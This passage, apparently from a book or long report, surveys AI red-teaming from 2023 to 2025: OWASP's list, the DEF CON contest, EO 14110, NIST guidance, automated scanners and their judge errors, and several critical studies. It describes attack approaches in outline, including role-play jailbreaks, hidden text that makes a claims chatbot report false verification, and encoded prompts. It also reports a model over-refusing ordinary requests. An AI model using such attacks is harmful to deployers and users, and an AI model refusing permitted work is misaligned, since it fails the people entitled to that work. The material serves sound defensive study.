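The project's charter covered both "security and safety issues", but the volunteers struggled with safety. Wilson said that one of their most heated arguments was about what counted as a vulnerability, and that he had started to talk about "AI safety" more than "AI security" because so many of the proposed entries involved human behaviour.

Several concerns from safety research had no entry. After the alignment entry was removed, nothing on the list dealt directly with a model that pursues the wrong objective. Bias appears chiefly as a possible result of poisoned data, although a model can also learn to treat people unfairly from data that nobody has tampered with. Offensive replies, the main subject of early red-teaming at DeepMind and Anthropic, have no entry. OWASP also used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, so requests for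 help with a weapon are covered by little more than a passing reference to "dangerous" information.

There is a good argument for these omissions. OWASP wrote for developers who build applications on somebody else's model and can restrict what it may do but cannot retrain it. A shorter list of problems they can fix is probably more useful to them than a complete one. However, customers will blame the firm whose chatbot insulted them, no matter who trained the model.

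### Two contests

The public event at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, covered a wider range of harms. The non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it with the AI Village, a group that runs events at the convention. According to their press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), 2,244 people took part, and they exchanged an average of about 74 messages each. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, describes it as the first public event of its kind.

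*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, and that the winners received a graphics card. In one task, the model played a company's systems administrator and the contestant played an employee who had to persuade it, without using prompt injection, to grant administrator rights. Another task was to make the model claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's licence. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists the main themes as information integrity, privacy and harm to society. A biased or false answer could therefore count as a finding, which it rarely would in a penetration test.

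The full results appeared on 3 April 2024, nearly eight months after the contest. The organisers had collected more than 17,000 conversations and reported that some of the most successful approaches, such as asking for a story or a role-play, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. That makes them hard for guardrails to catch, because guardrails look for text that resembles an attack. By April 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models, so the findings were of limited use to anyone choosing a product.

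The contest also could not show how often these models failed in ordinary use, because contestants were volunteers hunting for failures against the clock. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* notes that the report did not claim to settle how common the problems were. Humane Intelligence's researchers said that public red-teaming could not replace other measures and that the event had covered only text. The AI companies had agreed to take part, and some technology companies sponsored the event, which made it a weaker form of outside scrutiny than testing unwilling companies. The organisers' 2024 event was closer to a formal evaluation. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as "less flashy and more procedural".

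HackAPrompt, an online competition held earlier in 2023, had a much narrower aim and drew over 600,000 adversarial prompts. Entrants tried to make language models ignore their instructions and print a set phrase, with stronger defences at each level. A program could mark every attempt, which avoided the disagreements among reviewers that Ganguli and colleagues had run into at Anthropic. But the set phrase, like the nonsense word in the insurer example, shows little about harm, so HackAPrompt is much better evidence of the variety of attacks than of their consequences.

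### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two weeks after OWASP published version 1.1. The order's definition of AI red-teaming, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, listed harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse among the flaws to look for. It therefore covered most of the safety concerns that OWASP's volunteers had left out.

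The executive order was less demanding about the testers. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues had defined a red team as an independent group. The order said that "dedicated" teams most often did the work, often in collaboration with the AI's developers. A company's own employees could fit that description, and so could a contractor the company chose and paid.

The reporting duty applied to developers of very large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model known to be on the market at the time had used. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it had performed in red-team tests. Until federal testing guidance existed, they had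 to include the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, such as whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, or copy itself.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. It set no pass mark and at first let AI companies choose their own tests, but they could no longer keep all of their red-team results private. In the sociologists' terms, this was the first serious use of coercion in AI testing in the United States.

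The order also assigned tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that publishes voluntary technical guidance. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, especially for the largest models, and to extend its existing advice on AI risk to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It also had to help make testing environments available. NIST published the resulting guidance in 2024.

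President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the only requirement that companies report their test results to anyone else. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required regular reports, but had not completed it. NIST's guidance remained available because it had always been voluntary. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST shortly after the order, also survived, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

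### Security staff take on safety and bias

OWASP surveyed users of its list in early 2024, and the results suggest that companies were already giving security staff the broad remit in the order's definition. The technology journalist Mello reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, reposted by Malware News, that more than 100 people replied and that data privacy was their leading concern. Wilson told Mello he "was surprised that security people wanted more advice about things like safety and bias". He said application-security teams had not previously been responsible for these subjects but were "getting asked to help with them".

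A hundred self-selected replies cannot establish how common this was, and Wilson noted that many respondents came from new AI-security start-ups, which stood to gain from a broader subject. But he had little obvious reason to invent his surprise, since his own project had given such topics so little space. A plausible explanation is that managers recognised the word "red-teaming" and passed the work to the people who already did something by that name. If so, they were asking specialists in intrusion to judge whether a chatbot's answers were fair, which even people hired to do so often disagree about.

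The survey also showed that the new risks fitted poorly into the security profession's records. OWASP's other lists draw on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that numbers each known software flaw. Wilson explained that a website is either open to database injection or it isn't, whereas every language model accepts untrusted text and models differ in how vulnerable they are. His team was working with MITRE on ways to record such flaws.

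For the next edition, OWASP (2024) planned a longer process, with votes on the old entries, a call for new ones, and an analysis of data before a final vote on the ranking. In its June newsletter, OWASP (2024) listed several entries that contributors had proposed under the heading "Alignment, Safety & Trust", including one on replies that are hateful, biased or contrary to an organisation's values. The new edition had an entry on misinformation but still none on bias or alignment. Security teams could not yet cite an OWASP entry on bias when they asked for time or money to test a chatbot for it.

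## 2024: federal guidance and open-source scanners

On 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline set by Executive Order 14110, NIST published guidance on generative AI that included harmful bias among the main risks. This gave security teams a document to cite on bias, for which they could not cite OWASP. By then, several free programs could attack language models automatically, and the maker of at least one has since linked its tests to NIST's categories.

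### What NIST asks of an organisation that red-teams

NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers where a system will operate and what could go wrong there, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what to do about the results. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) applies these functions to systems that produce text or images.

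The profile names twelve risks. Prompt injection comes under information security, which is only one of them. Others include confident falsehoods, help with weapons, leaks of personal data, and components from suppliers that nobody can trace. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so an AI agent that acts against its developer's intentions of its own accord has no entry. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the number of suggested actions at more than 200. These are the main ones for red-teaming:

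| Function | What an organisation that red-teams should do |
|---|---|
| Govern | Write policies for red-teaming or outside evaluation; set minimum results for release; plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Map | Plan regular adversarial tests; use red-teaming to look for failures nobody foresaw |
| Measure | Decide where red-teaming would help most; check that the testers did not build the model; test for prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks; keep a copy of the testers' instructions; estimate the error in each metric; confirm that the results influenced the decision to release |
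| Manage | Record the reasons for accepting a risk; red-team again to see whether the precautions still work |

Under "govern", the insurer with the claims chatbot might set a rule that the chatbot cannot go live if hidden text makes it report a false verification in more than 1% of attempts. Under "map", somebody would note that clerks upload documents written by strangers. Under "measure", a person who did not build the chatbot would attack it. Under "manage", the insurer might take verification status only from its own records and then repeat the attack.

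NIST sets a mild condition for testers, who must not have worked on developing the same model. A colleague from another department could easily meet it. The framework also allows internal experts as an alternative to independent assessors. NIST suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, but each organisation decides how large its risk is.

NIST was more demanding about measurement. It asked organisations to build a measurement error model for each pre-release metric, estimating how far the metric departs from what it is supposed to represent, and to record the risks they cannot measure. It acknowledged that existing pre-release tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use, and that jailbreak attempts may not establish whether a model is reliable. It also said that the quality of red-teaming depends on the testers' background and expertise, and that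 their results need further analysis before anyone bases a policy on them.

### How voluntary guidance reaches suppliers

The profile is voluntary, and organisations may choose which of its actions to take, but it also affects firms that have never read it, mainly through their customers. NIST advises buyers of AI to write contracts that set security requirements and let them evaluate a supplier's processes, and to check suppliers against public databases of incidents and vulnerabilities. Buyers can also ask for a list of a product's software components and for attestation reports, in which an outside accountant examines the supplier's controls.

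If the insurer buys its chatbot instead of building it, its purchasing department can turn each of these suggestions into a question that any seller who wants the contract has to answer. NIST itself compels nobody, but DiMaggio and Powell count this kind of pressure from powerful customers as coercion.

Other firms have made the profile easier to use. Within four days, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) published a summary that highlighted red-teaming protocols among the suggested actions. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the profile to a general catalogue of security controls, so companies that already use the catalogue can see which of their controls correspond to the profile. PromptArmor advertises a service that evaluates suppliers against NIST's framework on 26 kinds of risk.

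These services save buyers a lot of work but probably leave out some of NIST's qualifications. NIST warned that not every action suits every organisation and that the right test depends on how people will use the system. A buyer who sends the same questionnaire to many suppliers can hardly account for these differences, and a supplier can answer "yes, annually" to a question about red-teaming even if the test took only ten minutes.

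### How a scanner works

A ten-minute red-team test usually involves a scanner. Garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo are open-source scanners, so anyone can download, read and alter them. *garak* (2024) introduces a program that works like Nmap, which finds the machines on a computer network by sending out packets of data and analysing the replies. Garak sends prompts instead of packets. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, grew out of Microsoft's own red-team operations, according to *PyRIT* (2024). Promptfoo comes from a start-up of the same name. OpenAI agreed to buy the start-up in 2026 and promised to continue the free version, as Kovacs reported in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

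All three roughly follow the three-step design that Perez and colleagues used at DeepMind in 2022. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) outlines Promptfoo's version.

A scan of the insurer's chatbot would begin with the user choosing risk categories. In Promptfoo, this means switching on plugins, modules that each produce attacks for one type of weakness, such as leaks of personal data or hate speech, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*. The scanner won't find weaknesses in categories the user didn't select.

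Next, the scanner loads or generates the attacks. Garak mostly loads them from a fixed stock based on published research, which makes it easier to compare scans from month to month. Promptfoo has a model write them for the application being tested, so the insurer's chatbot might face requests about claims and repairs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues for application-specific attacks, giving the example that testing a bank's chatbot with attacks unrelated to banking can produce a misleading success rate.

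The scanner then sends each attack prompt to the target, either as it stands or after translating, encoding or rewording it. PyRIT can also hold a conversation, in which the attacking model adapts each message to the target's last reply until the attack succeeds or the program reaches a limit. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a careful user sends each attack more than once. The user must also decide whether to test the model alone or the complete chatbot with its documents, tools and guardrail.

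A program called a judge (a "detector" in garak and a "grader" in Promptfoo) decides whether each attack succeeded. The simplest judges search the reply for particular words, a method that takes little compute and is easy to check. Others pass the reply to a language model with written criteria. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as the default model for grading, but users can choose another.

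The scanner then groups the failures into categories that buyers and auditors recognise. Promptfoo links its tests to OWASP's list, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A user can also select a framework in Promptfoo, such as NIST's, and run the tests the company has assigned to it.

The OWASP labels fit fairly well, because the list and the scanner both deal with weaknesses in applications. NIST's framework, however, is mostly about what people in an organisation do. For example, Promptfoo offers a set of tests for item 1.1 of the "measure" function, under which an organisation should choose its metrics, starting with the most serious risks, and document whatever it will not measure. A chatbot's replies cannot show whether the insurer's staff have done so, but an auditor who sees the NIST label on a scan report might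 reasonably assume that they have.

Finally, the scanner produces a report. Garak's includes every prompt, reply and verdict, so that an engineer can check the details. Promptfoo's *Getting started* recommends running scans regularly during development, partly to demonstrate improvement over time. Regular scans help because a new feature can reopen an old weakness. NIST has since distinguished red-teaming, which it describes as adversarial prompting or stress testing by human testers, from "model testing" with a prepared set of prompts. By that definition, a scan with garak's fixed set of prompts is closer to model testing.

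### When the judge is wrong

Most readers of a scan report will notice the attack success rate, which can depend more on the judge than on the chatbot. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 attacks and 2% of them succeed. If the judge catches 90% of the successes but also wrongly flags 10% of the failures, the reported success rate will be 11.6%.

| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
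| Attacks that truly succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attacks that truly failed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The report therefore shows a success rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true one:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 1.8% + 9.8% = 11.6%

Only 18 of the 116 flagged replies are real successes, so an engineer reviewing them will mostly read false alarms, much like the engineers who received a thousand tickets at Steve Wilson's old company. The measured success rate is too high because failures far outnumber successes, which gives the judge many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a success. If half of the attacks succeeded, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the same judge would produce a measured rate of 50%. If 90% succeeded, the measured rate would be only 82%.

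The insurer can correct the figure if it knows how often the judge errs. Even if every attack failed, this judge would report a rate of 10%, so the insurer subtracts that first. A true success has a 90% chance of a flag and a failure has a 10% chance, a difference of 80 percentage points, so the insurer then divides by 80%:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

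true rate = (11.6% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 2%

This is a simple example of the measurement error model that NIST asks for. The two error rates are hard to measure because somebody has to read a sample of replies and compare their own verdicts with the judge's. If the insurer put the false-alarm rate at 9% instead of 10%, the corrected figure would be 3.2%. At 11% it would be 0.8%, and at 12% it would fall below zero, which is impossible. A sample of 100 failed attacks would estimate the false-alarm rate only to within about six points either way, so people might have to read several thousand for a reliable correction.

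When few attacks succeed, it usually takes less work to have a person read every reply the judge flagged. In this example, the person would read 116 replies and confirm 18 as successful attacks. The judge catches only 90% of successes, so dividing 18 by 0.9 corrects for the ones it missed and gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

Progress can also be hard to see in an uncorrected rate. If the insurer's engineers halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would drop only from 11.6% to 10.8%, and two scans of 1,000 attacks could easily differ by that much by chance. Srivastava and colleagues note that a success rate applies to one session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest repeating the scan to get a typical value.

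All of this assumes that the human reader is right. That is a safe assumption when checking whether a model obeyed a hidden instruction to say a nonsense word, but less safe when judging offensive or dangerous replies, because Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had worked.

### Four scanners compared

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research measured how often scanners misjudge models' replies. They tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard's scanner and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on code that models write. The team ran each scanner against GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R and Mistral Small, using about 5,000 prompts in all, then labelled more than a thousand replies by hand and compared these labels with the scanners' verdicts.

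Every scanner made a notable number of errors. Garak had the largest margin of error, up to 26%, which Brokman and colleagues say corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT and Giskard, which mainly use language models as judges, were more reliable than the two tools that mostly match words or patterns.

In the published examples, one judge treated the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the model had just said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. A language-model judge recognised harmful advice in a reply but passed it because the reply also contained a refusal. Conversely, one scanner failed a chatbot that had properly refused to help with hacking, because a model in the scanner had invented a rule that the chatbot should include a reporting mechanism.

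In four of the five published examples, the judge missed an attack that had worked, which makes a system look safer than it is. The judge's errors in the insurer's scan had the opposite effect. Five selected examples cannot show how common missed attacks are.

Brokman and colleagues' comparison of the attacks is less convincing. They found that garak had the widest variety of attacks and the most effective ones, with success rates from about 20% to nearly 70% depending on the category. But each scanner's own judge scored its attacks, and garak's judge had the largest errors. Scores from different scanners are also hard to compare, since garak's jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 55% on GPT-4o, compared with 9% for PyRIT's.

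They propose that regulators set minimum standards for judges. A scanner whose judge fell below a certain accuracy for one type of weakness would not qualify as a test for that weakness, even if the scanner contained suitable attacks. This rule seems sensible and fairly easy to implement, because it mainly requires a shared set of replies that people have already labelled.

The results apply to scanner versions from the second half of 2024 and may not hold for current ones. More capable models are now available as judges, and users can adjust them more easily. Promptfoo, which was not one of the four scanners tested, lets users give the judge sample verdicts or written guidance that overrides the default criteria. An investment firm, for example, might instruct the judge to accept any mention of a fund's name and fail only specific investment advice. This should prevent some of the errors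 that Brokman and colleagues found. But it also lets the system's developer decide what counts as a failure, so outsiders would need to see the guidance to interpret the score.

Some newer scanners also check more than the text of a reply. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* describes an open-source tool for testing AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The tool bases its final verdict on the whole conversation and the record of the tools that the agent used. Strands Agents advises developers to test an agent with its real tools attached, because weaknesses such as excessive agency appear only when the agent has something to misuse. If the insurer let its chatbot pay claims, a judge that read only the replies could miss a fraudulent payment.

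### What Microsoft's red team leaves to people

Microsoft's AI red team, which built PyRIT, has also written about the limits of such tools. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that covered over 100 products by October 2024. Some of the products were standalone models, and others were complete systems, such as assistants built around a model. The earlier PyRIT paper reports more than 100 operations, which doesn't quite match the count in *Lessons*. Siva Kumar, first author of the 2020 interviews with 28 organisations, also co-wrote *Lessons*.

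Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, but it has since spent more of its effort on harmful content. As the number of products and the range of risks grew, testing everything by hand became impractical. The team now uses PyRIT heavily to vary prompts, run attacks, score replies and estimate how often a failure occurs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless warn against using automation to remove people from the process. People have to decide what to test, and the team recommends starting from a potential harm and working back to how an attacker might cause it. The same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Knowing what a model can do also saves effort. For instance, a small model that cannot read encoded text does not need testing with encoded attacks.

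People also design attacks that combine several weaknesses in a system, including ordinary software faults. In one operation, the team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component through which an attacker might have reached internal systems. A scanner that only sends prompts to a model would probably have missed this flaw. The team also found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as methods that compute the best input, as early work on image classifiers did. Those methods usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow.

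Benchmarks also can't measure harms that nobody has defined yet. When models became more persuasive, the team had to think through how a criminal might use them before anyone could write a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues see red-teaming and benchmarks as complementary, since red-teaming can identify a new harm and a benchmark can then compare many models on it.

The team found that language models scored replies well on simple matters, such as hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliably on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations, the team had to ask specialists whether a reply was dangerous. The team also tested one family of Microsoft models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training had been only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. The team did not know whether this would hold for languages with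 less training data, or how far the definition of harm should change from one country to another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most safety research assumes a hostile user, although people also come across harmful replies by accident. They think the accidental case is probably worse, even when the reply is the same. Attack success rates don't measure it, because it involves no attack.

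These conclusions come from the team's experience, not from a controlled comparison of people and programs testing the same product. The testers also work for the company whose products they test, although separate product teams are responsible for the fixes. But the team built a popular scanner, so it has little reason to exaggerate the scanner's shortcomings. Its finding about specialist subjects is the most likely to be out of date, since the models available as judges have improved a lot since 2024.

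Better models help less when there is no agreed right answer. The team has tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including a user who had lost a loved one and another who expressed an intent to harm themselves. It was still working with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones.

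## 2024–2025: studies of what red-teaming had become

Microsoft's testers described their own work; other researchers studied AI red-teaming in 2024 and 2025 through public reports, interviews and comparisons with network security. Most found its methods loose and its reporting thin, but they disagreed about how closely AI testers should copy the security profession.

### Six exercises under one name

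In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to establish what AI companies and researchers meant by "red-teaming". They searched for reports and news stories about recent exercises and analysed six: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of two versions of Claude, and the public contest at DEF CON. They compared each exercise's purpose, the model testers received, who did the testing and what happened afterwards.

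Some exercises had a narrow purpose, such as Anthropic's testing of Claude 2 for national security risks, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. OpenAI and Microsoft used early results to decide what to test next, while the other exercises ran for a single round. Microsoft also used the term "red-teaming" for open-ended experiments to find out what a model could do.

In two cases, specialists tested for six or seven months before release. Crowd workers and contest visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to choose harms that were easy to provoke, so perhaps nobody tried the harder attacks. Most testers used the model through an API, but some specialists received a version without its safeguards. Teams that automated their attacks usually also needed the model's internal parameters. Two companies that both said they had red-teamed a model could therefore have run quite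 different tests with different access to the model.

Every exercise found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. No developer decided against releasing its model as a result. Developers proposed fixes but often gave too little detail for others to check them. Feffer and colleagues found published examples of harmful replies in three of the six cases, and only Anthropic's crowd-worker study had released all its attacks. Nobody had published the full cost of an exercise.

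No developer in the six cases withheld a model, but this is limited evidence about whether red-teaming can stop a release. Fixing a fault before release is also a good outcome, and a search of public reports would be unlikely to find a product that a company had quietly dropped. All six cases also date from 2023 or earlier. Still, Feffer and colleagues offer a plausible reason to expect the same result elsewhere. In-house testers may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, and outside testers can recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams that must disclose their recommendations.

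### Disputed harms and "security theater"

The same team collected 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks and sorted them by the kind of risk tested. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or its danger, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree that a model should never produce such output, as with leaked private data. Of the papers, 69 dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive risks, 14 with both and 2 with neither.

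Feffer and colleagues think that this balance is wrong. For example, researchers often ask a model how to build a bomb, although similar information is on Wikipedia. An answer shows that the safeguard can fail, but not that the answer endangers anybody. Training a model to avoid disputed content can also make it overcautious, and they cite research in which a model would not help someone buy a can of Coke.

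The division is less tidy than the numbers make it look, and the team concedes that real risks lie on a spectrum. Even a leaked telephone number may need context to judge, as when DeepMind's chatbot gave out the number of a suicide hotline. By the paper count, most researchers had chosen problems where the measure of success was open to argument, but that doesn't show that disputed harms get too much attention, since they may take more work to study.

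Feffer and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet" or "security theater", a phrase for measures that make people feel protected without protecting them much. They accept that companies may do effective work in private. Their criticism is of the habit of offering red-teaming, as public documents define it, in response to every worry a regulator might have about a model's safety. From the public evidence, an outsider could seldom tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one.

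Feffer and colleagues found some support in the comments NIST collected while preparing its guidance under the 2023 executive order. Even companies with red-teaming experience asked NIST for a clearer definition, and Google complained that people used the term as a "catch-all". The researchers thought many replies from small companies read like "sales pitches" for their own products.

Companies and civil society groups disagreed over who should do the testing. Google and Intel wanted a standard but resisted the part of it that would let more outsiders in. Google wanted to require outside testers only where "necessary and technologically feasible", and argued that companies need not publish many of the weaknesses that testers find. Intel preferred to start with technical staff and add other specialists as needed, to control the cost. Mozilla asked for independent audits and red-teaming, and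 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted testers who resembled a system's future users.

### Testing the model and missing the system

Majumdar and colleagues made a different complaint in 2025, that AI red-teaming had lost part of its original purpose. The military practice had included arguing against one's own side's plans. After Israeli analysts failed to see the warning signs of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to challenge whatever view prevailed. AI companies, by contrast, mostly look for bad replies from a model they have already built, when it is late to question the product's design.

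Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at two levels. At the micro level, testers attack the model to learn its limits, find unusual inputs that reveal unexpected behaviour, and discover risks before release. At the macro level, a team that includes lawyers, managers and specialists in the subject questions the whole system through seven stages of its life. For the insurer's claims chatbot, the macro level might produce questions like these:

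| Stage | A question for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Inception | Do the clerks need a chatbot, or would a better search form do? |
| Design | Why should the model have any say in whether a colleague has verified a claim? |
| Data | Which kinds of customer or repair hardly appear in the examples it learned from? |
| Development | Could a faulty outside software package alter its behaviour? |
| Deployment | Can the clerks keep working if an update fails? |
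| Maintenance | Would anybody notice if its advice slowly got worse? |
| Retirement | Who still holds the uploaded invoices? |

Findings at each level should inform work at the other. If a tester finds that hidden text fools the model, the team should return to the design, and if the insurer lets customers upload documents themselves, the testers should change their attacks. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend continued monitoring after release and special attention to AI agents that work with people, tools and one another, because such agents may fail in combination even if each passes its own test. For flaws that affect several companies, they favour coordination centres that forward each report to everyone who subscribes to a matching tag, such as the name of a model.

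The insurer's case illustrates their argument well, because the design question leads to a fix that no test of the model alone would suggest. But Majumdar and colleagues present no new data and report no organisation that tried the scheme and found more faults. Their picture of current practice also isn't true of every company. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's work as emulating real attacks on complete systems, and one of their findings was an outdated component in ordinary software.

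The scheme also widens the definition of red-teaming further. If the term covers everything from the decision to build a product to the deletion of its old data, it is hard to say which parts of careful management are not red-teaming. This worsens the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues criticised. Majumdar and colleagues concede that the scheme would be difficult to coordinate and that practices from network security may not transfer to AI.

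Majumdar is affiliated with Vijil, an AI testing company, and with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. A testing company could gain from a broader idea of what needs testing, but much of the advice would be hard to sell as software, and a customer who asked whether it needed AI at all might not buy anything.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

Public reports and frameworks contain little information about what happens when a tester brings bad news to a manager. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited participants through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, and through referrals from early participants. They revised their questions after two trial interviews, and the remaining 15 interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and settled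 their differences by discussion.

The interviewees included in-house testers, engineers who did red-teaming on top of another job, employees of outsourcing firms and university researchers. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described cases in which it came just before release. A serious finding at that point requires expensive changes and delays the product. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss was already hinting that the red team should let the defenders (the blue team) win to avoid trouble later.

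Another tester worked for an outsourcing firm on a weather-forecasting system. His team first made it report invented disasters, which managers thought might attract attention on social media. Then the team got into the systems behind the forecasts and paused the sensors. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop.

Ren and colleagues have no budget figures, but they report differences in staff and computing power. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another organisation, four part-time interns made up the whole red team. An engineer at an online shopping company said that the market leaders could emphasise security, while firms trying to catch up were mainly concerned with avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. Ren and colleagues conclude that such firms tend to prioritise making models more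 capable over safety tests when allocating scarce processors.

Managers and regulators also influenced what the testers looked for. At a social media platform, four people each monitored part of a fixed list of keywords, and one of them said that their discussions never went beyond the list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. The engineer at the shopping company said her firm aimed to be the "second least" compliant, because regulators would probably punish only the worst offender and the safest product would annoy customers.

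Some limits on testing came from habit. In-house testers knew how their colleagues had trained the model, and one interviewee said this led them to look for faults where the developers expected them. A manager told another team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already described online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed them. That assumption is risky, and avoiding known attacks works against regular scanning, which depends on repeating them. Eleven interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

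Ren and colleagues relate this to decoupling, the separation of formal policy from actual work. They distinguish a company that adopts a safety policy and ignores it from one that carries out its policy without achieving the policy's purpose. The keyword testers are a good example of the second case. They went through their lists as instructed, but checking for banned words could not reveal whether a chatbot had misled or harmed anyone.

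The interviews give only the testers' side. The managers might have had reasons for stopping the weather test that a junior employee of a contractor never heard. A sample of 17 people, some recruited by other participants, also cannot show how common such pressure is. The keyword lists probably result largely from Chinese regulation and may have no close equivalent elsewhere. Late testing and fear of delay are more general problems, and the interviews give concrete examples of the conflicting interests that concerned Feffer and colleagues. Testing went better at a company that made an AI system for psychological therapy, where the testers arranged for a human counsellor to help any user who showed signs of distress during the tests.

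### Rules of engagement

Sinha and colleagues propose to address many of these faults by making AI red-teaming a branch of cyber red-teaming. Three of the seven researchers, Sinha, Feffer and Heidari, had also worked on the 2024 study that found AI red-teaming vague and unstructured, so the proposal is partly a response to their own earlier criticism.

They point out that an organisation and its cyber red team normally settle their obligations before anybody attacks anything. They divide the duties roughly as follows:

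| Subject | The organisation under test | The red team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | States which systems are open to attack, which attackers to imitate and what results it needs | Advises from experience, then follows the rules and puts the organisation's goals first |
| Legal protection | Protects testers who act in good faith | Stays within the agreed limits |
| Publication | Permits it after a grace period | Reports through the agreed channel first |
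| Warning others | Settles who will do it and keeps the team informed | Does it if responsible, and otherwise follows up |

AI testing often lacks even the second of these protections. According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not cover good-faith security research, so a tester who breaks a model's rules to expose a fault may risk losing her account or worse. Researchers also often skip the customary private warning to the developer.

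A fix at one company does little for the users of another if nobody is responsible for passing on the warning. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data and told OpenAI. Feffer and colleagues note that the company changed the product and its terms of use only after the researchers had published their paper, 90 days after the first warning. Google later released models with the same weakness, which Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented.

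Sinha and colleagues also want a different way to record weaknesses that have no fix. Ordinary security has one catalogue for types of weakness and another for specific flaws in specific products. AI testers could do the same, listing prompt injection as a type and each working attack as a separate flaw. An insurer could then close the record for one hidden line in an invoice without claiming to have solved prompt injection.

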